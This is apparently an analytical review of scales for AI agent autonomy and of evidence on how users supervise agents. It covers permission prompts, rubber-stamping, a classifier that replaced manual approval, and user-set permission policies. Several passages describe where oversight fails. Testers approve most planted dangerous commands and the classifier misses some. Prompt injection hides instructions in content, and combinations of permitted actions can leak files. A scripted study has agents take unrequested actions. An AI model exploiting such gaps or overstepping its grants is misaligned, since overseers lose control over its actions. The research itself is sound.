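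The five-role framework doesn't repeat the mistake of merging autonomy with capability. Its separation of the two is also close to Bradshaw and colleagues' separation of self-directedness from self-sufficiency. The match isn't perfect, because self-sufficiency depends on the situation, while a benchmark score comes from a fixed set of tasks.

The roles also don't form a roadmap, since Feng and colleagues don't treat a higher level as better. A company could still advertise L5 as the goal, but that would contradict their account.

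Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint about order applies only in part. The user's control over the work shrinks fairly steadily from L1 to L5, but the amount of contact between user and agent peaks at L2. Someone who uses the level to estimate how much of the user's time an agent will take could therefore easily get it wrong.

The task force also insisted that no system is fully autonomous, because people supervise every system to some degree. L5 describes only what the user can do, so it is consistent with this view. The developer of an L5 agent still chooses its tools and environment, and may be able to change or withdraw it.

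### Criticisms that still apply

The objection to giving a whole system one level is the hardest to answer using the five roles. In Feng and colleagues' running example, the user keeps the same role from the first plan to the finished report. But a user might want to work out the research questions together with the agent, leave it to collect the sources, and approve each dataset before the analysis. That combines three roles in one task, much as the pilots combined features of their autopilots. Safin and Balta grade each step instead, which is closer to what the task force recommended but gives up the single label.

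The five roles only partly avoid the substitution mistake. Their names reflect that the person's job changes, since approving a plan is different work from writing one. But the running example keeps the request the same at all five levels, which assumes that people would keep asking for the same report whoever did most of the work. By the law of stretched systems, an approver with time to spare would soon be supervising several agents at once. That person would still be at L4, even though approving the actions of ten agents is a very different job from approving those of one.

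The roles also describe only one user at a time. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to the automation. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. Feng and colleagues help with the first decision, since they consider how agents at different levels would work together, but they don't discuss several people sharing one agent.

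Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism of weak predictions also applies to some of Feng and colleagues' claims. Their definitions don't predict anything, and a developer can use them without accepting a theory of human performance. But Feng and colleagues also recommend levels for particular kinds of work, such as L4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, based on reasoning, not experiments. Predictions of this kind proved unreliable for the older scales.

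A further difficulty arises at L3, where the agent begins to lead the planning. This is roughly the boundary where Onnasch and her colleagues found the worst results after automation failed. L3 is also where the user may lose the ability to take over, so if their finding is right, the scale removes this control at about the point where people would start to use it badly. But a user whose L4 agent has produced a flawed report still has to repair it, without having chosen the sources, datasets or analysis.

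The comparison has limits. In those experiments the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task, so they knew something had gone wrong. An agent can finish a report with a wrong figure in it, and its user has to notice the error before recovering from it. It also matters whether the user is more like the students or the nuclear operators. A programmer reviewing code in a language she has used for years might keep track of an agent's work fairly well, while someone who asks for a report on an unfamiliar subject has much less to check it against.

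## Whether autonomy can be separated from capability

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, though it seems natural to give agents more autonomy as they improve, because users have fewer mistakes to catch. Morris and colleagues tie each level of autonomy to the capability that makes it practical.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Feng and colleagues count Morris and colleagues among those who suggest that powerful models belong at the higher levels. But Morris and colleagues don't require anyone to use the highest level, and they thought a general model with uneven skills might work at a higher level on the tasks it does best. That is close to the claim that a fairly weak agent can run alone on a simple job. Much of the remaining dispute comes from using "autonomy" to mean different things.

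### Autonomy granted, usable and exercised

Granted autonomy is what the developer or the organisation running the agent allows it to do without its user. Usable autonomy is how much a user can leave the agent alone and still get acceptable work. Exercised autonomy is how much the agent works alone on a particular job, which also depends on how often the user steps in.

Suppose a coding agent is allowed to edit any file in a project without asking. On its own, it fixes small bugs reliably but does larger redesigns badly. Its user watches closely and interrupts every few minutes. The agent's granted autonomy is high, its usable autonomy is high only for small bugs, and its exercised autonomy is low.

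Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the developer designed the agent, so they mean granted autonomy. When Morris and colleagues pair working arrangements with levels of capability, they mostly mean usable autonomy. Both can be right, because capability limits how much autonomy is usable but not how much someone can grant. For example, a user can switch off the approval prompts on an agent that fails most of its tasks.

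*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts capability and permission on separate scales for use at ExxonMobil. An assessor first grades what an agent can do, from C1 (it returns results when called) to C5 (it could run an entire operation). This grade determines the highest level of autonomy the agent may be given. The autonomy levels run from A1, where a person calls the agent for one small task at a time, to A5, where it acts alone within policies that people wrote in advance. The assessor then chooses a level, up to that maximum, where the risk is acceptable.

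They describe two systems that the company runs one level below the ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete analytical tasks on its own (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2), partly because engineers can't undo a choice of the wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

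These cases show that a company can grant an agent less autonomy than its capability would allow. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system at any level, so the cases don't show that the ceilings are in the right place. Their table also never lets a C2 agent go above A2, which conflicts with their own remark that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope.

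Grading capability by task would remove the conflict. *Soei* (2026) proposes that a coding agent earn its autonomy level separately for each class of task by meeting measured standards, and lose it automatically if results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. This deliberately ties granted autonomy to usable autonomy, but it is still consistent with the view that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer has to choose to adopt the rule.

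### Roles that need judgement

Capability does limit the design in one respect. An agent that always asks the user, or never asks, doesn't need to judge when to ask, but one that asks selectively does. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a user experiment with three versions of a message-writing agent. One needed the participant's approval or edits before it sent anything, and another sent everything without asking. The third asked only when it detected a risk, so its performance was limited by how well it detected risks.

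The consultant and approver roles have the same weakness. A developer can instruct a weak model to consult the user about matters of preference and end up with an agent that asks about trivial choices but not important ones. The agent is nominally L3, but its user doesn't have a consultant's influence over the work. Morris and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 that their higher levels may work well only if the AI is good at things like knowing when to ask for help.

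A developer can deliver the L5 role with almost any model, although the results may be terrible, and can enforce a rule like "approve every action" in ordinary software. The middle levels depend more on the model, because it has to be good at asking the user for input. A model that is excellent at the task itself may still be poor at this, so the link between autonomy and capability is narrower than people usually assume.

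### How assisted evaluation works

An ordinary benchmark tests whether an agent can complete tasks alone. Feng and colleagues think that this can't measure autonomy by itself, and they propose a test in which the agent has a standby user, who can be a person or another AI. The testers choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, T. The procedure is then:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is L5.
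2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who does what an approver would do, such as granting or refusing permission. The user logs each action or keeps a diary.
3. If it still falls short, the user adds the kind of help a consultant would give. The user becomes more involved in each new round until the agent reaches T.
4. The testers read the record of the successful round and match it to the description of a level.

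An agent needs five rounds to earn an L1 rating this way, which could be expensive. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect. If the agent succeeds, they run another round with less user involvement, and if it fails, they run one with more.

Feng and colleagues present this as a sketch and leave several choices open, including the value of T.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an agent that fixes bugs. The agent makes its own plan and asks the user only to approve each file change. This is an L4 design with a long list of actions that need approval. Testers set T at 80% of the bugs in their test set. The company later replaces the model and changes nothing else in the product. All the figures are invented.

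| Help from the user | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 85% |
| Approvals | 71% | No need to test |
| Consultation | 84% | No need to test |
| Rating | L3 | L5 |

The new rating describes the user as an observer, but the product still asks for every approval, so the user's job has not changed. The first rating was also wrong about the design, since the product never asked its user for advice.

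The ratings also depend on the threshold. With T at 70%, the old model would be L4, and at 60% it would be L5. A developer could get a particular rating by choosing T after seeing the scores. Chance also affects the ratings. If the test set had 100 bugs, a score of 84% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 76% to 90%, so testers couldn't be confident that the old model had passed.

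### Does the test measure capability?

The autonomy test that Feng and colleagues sketch mostly measures usable autonomy, which depends heavily on capability. This is because the test finds the minimum involvement an agent *needs* to pass, although they first write that it should measure how much involvement the agent *requests*. A developer can decide how much involvement an agent requests, but how much it needs depends on how good it is at the task.

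*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex kind of task it can complete from start to finish above a set success rate, with statistical confidence. This method tests agents on increasingly hard tasks without human help, whereas assisted evaluation keeps the tasks the same and adds help. Under either method, a better model would get a higher grade even if the product around it stayed the same.

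The first round also has a practical problem. In the example, nobody is available to approve changes, so the agent would stop at its first approval prompt. The testers could switch the prompts off, but then they would be testing a different product. If they left the prompts on, both models would score close to zero in that round. The new model would presumably pass in the second round and get L4, which matches the design. The old model would still get L3, so changing the model would still change the rating.

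Assisted evaluation can also rate an agent as less autonomous than it is, which is a more worrying error. An agent might delete files and send emails without asking, but do its job so badly that it passes the evaluation only when a person directs each step. Assisted evaluation would rate it L1, the level with the most user control, even though the product doesn't give the user that control.

### What a defender could reply

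A defender could point to the fourth step, which bases the final level on the record of what the user did. If testers left the product's prompts on and the record showed a long series of approvals, they would conclude that the user was an approver. This is a good reply, but it works only if testers treat the agent's requests as evidence, which the rule that an agent is L5 if it reaches T alone doesn't allow.

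A second reply is that Feng and colleagues want the test to help a developer decide which level to claim, as well as to help others check the claim. Usable autonomy is relevant to the developer's decision, since a score of 62% alone is a good reason not to release an agent at L5, whatever its settings allow. The score is much less useful for checking a claim about how a finished product treats its user.

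The strongest reply is that assisted evaluation can reveal dangers that a test without any user would miss. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that fails to do so alone. If the L4 agent succeeds once a user gives a simple approval, the two pose similar risks. Assisted evaluation would show how little help an agent needs to do something harmful. This is useful to know, but it is still a fact about what the agent can do.

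Agents also need some help for reasons unrelated to their capability. If two files disagree about a date format and only the user knows which is right, even an excellent agent has to ask. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a model to score how independently an agent worked, and it sensibly lowers the score only for unnecessary steering, not for essential questions. Assisted evaluation could adopt this rule to measure usable autonomy more accurately, but it would be no closer to measuring the level of autonomy set by the agent's design.

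### Changing the test to measure design

Testers could measure granted autonomy by keeping the product's default settings and changing what they record. The standby user would answer whatever the agent asked and otherwise not intervene. The testers would sort the agent's requests into open questions, requests for approval, requests for passwords, and offers to hand over work. They would report the success rate separately, so a product that failed most of its tasks could still have a clear autonomy level.

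The user's role includes more than answering the agent's requests, so the testers would also have to try the controls. They could edit the plan, take over halfway through, refuse an approval, or leave a request unanswered, and record what the agent did. The tasks would need to include occasions when an agent ought to ask, such as a payment or a choice that depends on the user's taste. Otherwise, an L4 agent would look the same as an L5 one. The testers could also repeat everything with a different model in the same product. If the level changed, the developer's settings alone would not determine it.

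A simple number could accompany the level. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents for molecular science, suggests reporting a mandatory human-intervention rate:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{gate}}{N_{decision}}$$

N_gate is the number of points where a person must step in, and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. If a workflow has 20 such decisions and a person must approve all of them, the rate is 1. If the developer removes 15 of the approvals, the rate falls to 0.25. Replacing the model doesn't change the rate if the workflow stays the same.

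*Defining AI Agents* includes a similar-sounding measure, the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to approve, undo or otherwise correct an agent's actions while it runs. A better model can lower this rate by making fewer mistakes, so the rate is closer to a measure of exercised autonomy.

The mandatory rate also has weaknesses. Someone has to judge which decisions are consequential. The rate also counts an open question and a yes-or-no approval equally, so it can't distinguish L3 from L4.

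### Reading the code instead

Researchers can also keep the model's ability out of the grade by assessing an agent without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed inspecting the code that connects a model to its tools and users. They tried this on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of agents, and on ten applications that developers had built with it. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, each on a three-grade scale.

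| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest grade | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
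| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Agreement here is Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The overall figure was 0.64.

The raters mostly looked for particular settings. For the human-in-the-loop attribute, for example, AutoGen has a setting with three values. With "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone. In the invented example, replacing the model would not change the settings, so the score would stay the same. Unlike assisted evaluation as sketched, code inspection therefore measures granted autonomy.

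Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how the user and agent interact. For example, the "always" setting doesn't record whether the agent is asking for advice or approval. Even on "always", an agent with an automatic reply can continue after a delay if nobody answers. Cihon and colleagues add that one agent may consult the user while several others work out of sight with the setting on "never". They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on the actions involved.

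Code inspection also can't show whether the model follows rules written into its prompt, such as Codex's instructions on when to ask permission.

Actions and environment are closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency, so a high score on either is weak evidence about the user's role. The raters agreed least about actions, because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

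The pilot casts some doubt on the idea that autonomy is a deliberate choice. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight, though Composio, one exception, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protected container. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the people who write the frameworks often set an agent's autonomy, and the developer who releases it may hardly have considered the question. The pilot covered ten applications, which is too few to be sure, and the researchers picked half of them because they considered them significant.

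### What would settle the dispute

There seems to be no published trial of assisted evaluation. *Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey, describes the proposal but reports no results, and says that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Cihon and colleagues suggested comparing their scores with tests of running agents, but this comparison doesn't seem to have been published either.

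Products with several permission modes already vary the autonomy they grant while the model stays the same. It is still unknown whether a design keeps the user's role stable when the model changes. To test this, researchers could build five versions of one product, one for each role, and run each version with a weak, a middling and a strong model on the same tasks with real users. They would record what the agent asked, which controls worked, how often the agent succeeded and what damage it did.

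If Feng and colleagues are right, the user's role should depend on the version and barely on the model, even if success rates differ widely. If the L3 and L4 versions work as intended only with the strong model, then capability limits the roles a developer can offer, and calling autonomy and capability independent would be misleading. The same data would show whether a weak model with a closely involved user can match a strong model working alone, which would help anyone choosing between a better model and more supervision.

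*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) uses part of this design. It varies the instructions of supply-chain agents across the five user roles, one tier of the system at a time, while the other tiers stay at L3. Repeating this with models of different strengths would test whether the instructions or the model determine how much the agent involves its user.

Even if autonomy can be separated from capability, developers may still increase the two together. The designers of Safin and Balta's document-sorting system, for example, removed a human check as its classifier improved. Records of what developers change after each model upgrade would show how common this is. If most of them remove approvals whenever the model improves, autonomy and capability will rise together in practice, and a forecast like the one Morris and colleagues made could be roughly right even though developers could choose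 otherwise.

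## Whether the assigned role matches what users do

Feng and colleagues define an agent's level by what its design lets the user do. Users can ignore the controls a design gives them or switch them off, so an accurate level can still misrepresent how people use the agent. Research on older machines is only a partial guide. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), that research studied trained operators of automation with fixed functions, while AI agents serve ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in plain language. The evidence on AI agents comes from product ratings, usage records and a few experiments, and it suggests that the levels describe users' options fairly well but their behaviour much less well, especially when the user is an approver.

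### Rating 30 products from their documentation

Staufer and colleagues applied the five roles to the 30 products in their index, published in February 2026. Kevin Feng, who devised the scale with McDonald and Zhang, co-authored the index. The index team gave each type of product a range of levels and looked more closely at one example of each type.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels | Example |
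|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 12 | L1 to L3 | ChatGPT Agent, L2 to L4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | Perplexity Comet, L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise agents, while someone designs them | 13 | L1 to L2 | HubSpot Breeze, L1 to L3 |
| The same agents once deployed | 13 | L3 to L5 | HubSpot Breeze, L5 |

Seven of the authors each answered a group of questions, such as those about autonomy and control, for every product. They read documentation, watched demonstrations, and opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. At least one other author reviewed each answer, and they settled 37 disagreements among 1,350 answers by discussion. Those answers cover all 45 questions per product, so the low count is weak evidence of how often people would disagree on a level. Reviewers are also likely to be more lenient when checking an existing rating than when rating from scratch. Developers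 had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

The ranges are wide partly because a user can have several roles in one product. In a chat product, ordinary chat can be L1 while a deep research task is somewhere from L3 to L5. An employee who builds an enterprise agent sets its triggers and permissions by hand, but the finished agent may run whenever an email arrives, with nobody involved.

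A range of levels can also reflect doubt about a single mode, and the reader can't tell when it does. Feng and colleagues had put Gemini Deep Research at L3 in 2025. Users' controls differ so much from L3 to L5 that giving the whole range leaves open most of what a buyer would want to know.

For platforms where customers build their own agents, the raters assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. HubSpot's Breeze agents need approval for their actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, so the deployed product is rated L5. Though this is a sensible way to look for risk, it describes the least supervised setup. If a company keeps the approvals, its users are approvers rather than the observers that L5 implies.

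It is also unclear who the user of a deployed enterprise agent is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. If a customer's complaint triggers the agent, the user is arguably the customer, who has no controls, not even an off-switch. The employee who built the agent has more control, but on some platforms the only options are to stop every agent or to withdraw the deployed one altogether.

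Ratings like these can show what developers tell the public about their controls, but not whether the controls work or how often anyone uses them.

### An entry requirement that doesn't match L2

To be included in the index, a product needed at least "intermediate" autonomy. Staufer and colleagues took the definition from level A.3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where the system does most tasks alone but leaves critical decisions to a person. They wrote that this level corresponds to L2.

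An A.3 agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale doesn't match L2, where the user shares the planning and the work. It is closer to L4 if the person only signs off on decisions, or to L3 if the person gives advice. Their next level down, where the principal has to stay engaged and ready to take control, is a better match for L2, although neither level mentions shared planning.

The mistake affects which products belong in the index more than it affects their ratings. If the requirement were L4, chat assistants that stop at L3 wouldn't qualify. The mistake also suggests that translating between scales is easy to get wrong, since it happened even though one of the scale's inventors co-wrote the index.

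One of the AI Agent Index's main findings, that few agents have disclosed safety evaluations, holds despite this problem. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those had a disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. A different reading of the levels could change the 13, but the gap in disclosure would remain because only four of all 30 agents had such evaluations.

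### What experienced users stop doing

Anthropic analyzed Claude Code usage records to see how often people turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

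A new user who approves every command looks like an L4 approver with a very long list of actions that need approval. Once the approvals are gone, the same user can still correct the agent, answer its questions, stop it and edit the files by hand. These controls fit L2 or L3, not L5, where the observer can't give the agent any input. The user also had these controls from the start, and so was never only an approver.

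By Feng and colleagues' definitions, the product's level hardly changes as its users gain experience, even though they go from checking each step to watching for trouble. None of the five roles is a good description of someone who lets the agent work and steps in now and then, which other writers call being "on the loop."

Even "watching" may overstate what users do. Users who interrupt 9% of turns may be reading along during the rest or doing something else, and the records don't show which. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

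Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase in auto-approval may also come from people changing a setting they never wanted. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the beginning, in which case the curve partly reflects which users stayed rather than what they learned.

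The agent's behaviour also affects the user's role. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So with the same settings, a person could act roughly as a consultant on a hard task and an observer on an easy one.

Anthropic also studied individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the calls and found a person involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Agents therefore had less oversight on tasks where they could make more mistakes, although someone may have checked the finished work later. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

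Anthropic concluded that autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together. One sign of this is that the longest turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026 instead of jumping with each new model. Feng and colleagues grade only the autonomy that the developer grants, so their levels are a loose guide to how people use an agent.

### When approval becomes a reflex

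Feng and colleagues worried that L4 users might approve everything without reading it (rubber-stamping). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has some of the most direct figures on this. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

This doesn't prove that people read plans but approve commands without checking them. Most commands are routine, so a careful reviewer might also approve 97% of them, and someone may reject a good plan because seeing it gave them a better idea. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to show them something they should refuse.

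Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

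The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. About 110 commands would have got past both. A person reviewing everything the classifier let through would have caught about one in twenty of its mistakes.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

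The setting probably made people look worse than they are, because they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a stake in the results, which it published in an announcement that it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still misses 11%. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that its classifier defeats prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

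Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people doing the most dangerous work may be more likely to choose manual approval.

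By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had given up at least some of their role as approvers, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as an option in March, and the company began making it the default on individual and team plans in August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so a user can become an approver partway through a session.

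Whether rubber-stamping changes an agent's level is debatable. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings imply. On Feng and colleagues' definition, the level stays at L4 because the design hasn't changed. Both views are defensible, but only the first takes into account whether anyone is checking a bank's payments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also lists evidence to collect: how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject, whether the prompt shows them the consequences, and whether they notice planted errors. This evidence describes the reviewer and the screen in front of them, so a rating based on documentation would not include it.

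### Reviewing finished code

Prompts interrupt people who are trying to get something else done. Reviewing finished work might be different, because checking is the whole task. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how programmers reviewed pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code) from coding agents. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub.

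Reviewers approved more requests as they gained experience, from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. They asked for changes half as often, and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a longer queue rather than closer reading.

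They think habituation is the best explanation but can't show it, because they had no measure of the code's quality. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But either habituation or better agents could explain that contrast.

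About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests, compared with 97% of permission prompts. This may be because a pull request is a finished piece of work that reviewers can read as a whole, and their decision doesn't hold up a job they are in the middle of. But many other things differ between the two settings.

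Some of these reviewers may not have been users in Feng and colleagues' sense, because someone else could have asked the agent for the change. The five-level scale doesn't cover a reviewer who isn't the user, even if that reviewer is the last person to check the agent's work.

### Experiments that change the user's part

Usage records can't separate the effect of a role from the kind of person who chooses it, but experiments can, by assigning roles at random. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The four conditions varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could intervene as the agent carried it out. Those who could intervene saw each action before it ran and could accept it, give feedback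 or specify a different action.

Everyone did the same six everyday tasks, and the researchers decided beforehand what counted as correct. Three of the agent's starting plans were correct and three had flaws. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
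| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Overall, user involvement made no reliable difference, but it helped when the agent had made a mistake that people could fix. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent skipped one unless someone split the step. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, and people who saw the choice could correct it. When the plan was already right, as in the alarm task, people who could edit it often made it worse.

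The users also couldn't tell which plans needed correcting. Between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones. Letting people edit plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and those involved in both stages reported a heavier mental load.

These results count against any simple rule that more involvement is safer, but they are weaker evidence about the five roles themselves. The condition with no involvement is close to L5, and the one with both kinds is closest to L2. But someone who edits the plan and then has to accept whatever the agent does is a collaborator at first and an observer afterwards, and no single level covers that. The study also scored everyone against the same correct trip, so it couldn't test the main reason for L3, which is that the user has preferences the agent doesn't know.

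*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) studied a more ordinary kind of work. Each of its 16 participants used two spreadsheet agents, a baseline and PISTA, which split its work into steps that people could inspect and change as it went along. Taking part affected the results, how well people understood the task, and how they saw their own role in it. The researchers concluded that oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. With so few participants and one kind of software, their conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis. The study does suggest measuring users' understanding as well as accuracy, since someone who understands a spreadsheet is in a better position to defend or repair it later.

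Neither study tests collaboration quite as Feng and colleagues describe it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people could edit the plan only before the work began. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that comes closer, and Kevin Feng later used it as an example of L2. A scientist and an agent share one document, divide the steps between them, and alternate between planning and doing. People can therefore change the plan after seeing some results, which is when many discover what they want.

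### Rules that users set in advance

If people approve too readily when prompted, it might help to have them decide beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each person supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

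One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model sorted the actions first and sent users only the doubtful ones. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approves everything | Model sorts first | Writes own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
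| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when prompted about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. Their difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but their difference from the second didn't. The rules failed mostly because people used them to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead were allowed automatically by a rule.

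In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions for every participant, but people still approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals weren't errors. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as going beyond the request, and nearly everyone allowed it, probably because they were happy with it. A better test is whether people contradicted themselves. Before the task, participants had said which of these actions they would never want an assistant to take. In the group that wrote rules, participants were asked 56 times to approve an action they themselves had ruled out, and they approved it 24 times.

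People in all three groups felt equally in control, so asking users whether they feel in control of an agent is a poor way to find out whether they are.

Yan's study has limits. The day was imaginary, so nobody's money was at risk, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also assigned the last 21 recruits to the rules group to even out the group sizes, though the result was similar without them. The study doesn't explain why people who wrote rules approved more when prompted. Perhaps having already chosen "ask" made a prompt feel like their own safeguard at work.

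Participants who were asked to approve every action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that approval works better when there are few prompts and each describes the action's consequences in plain language, as Yan's prompts did.

### A level for each kind of action

Some practitioners in computer security recommend setting a separate level for each kind of action instead of a single level for the agent. An agent that cleans up phishing emails might read every mailbox unsupervised but need a person's approval to delete a message or reply to anyone. A typical list separates reading, changing, sending, spending and deleting, because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm and some can't be undone. This approach sets levels for types of action wherever they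 occur, while Safin and Balta set them for steps in a workflow.

Browser agents that ask only at risky steps already set autonomy roughly action by action, and Outlook separates permission to send mail from permission to read and edit it. A per-action table also describes a product like Breeze better than "L5" does, because it can show which actions still need approval.

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions could cut the number of prompts sharply, because Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public platform were irreversible. But that estimate relies on a model's judgement of single actions, and many reversible mistakes are still harmful. Fewer prompts wouldn't guarantee attention either, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions.

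Sorting the actions is difficult. Yan built a classifier that read each tool's description and labelled what the tool could do. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, its full set of labels matched the human ones 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Coding agents' actions are even harder to sort, because a single shell command can read a file, send it somewhere and delete the original. Many Claude Code users had written rules that always allow Python, which in effect allow everything Python can do.

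Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. An agent allowed to read private files and post to a public website can leak the files without breaking either rule.

Who sets the levels also matters. Yan's participants in effect chose a role for each kind of action: "ask" made them approvers, "allow" made them little more than observers, and "never" barred the agent from the action. Most chose to be approvers and then approved too many requests. A security team that sets levels for a whole company has more time and expertise, and can give each permission an expiry date so that someone has to reconsider it. No published study seems to have compared such teams with individual users to see whether they do better.

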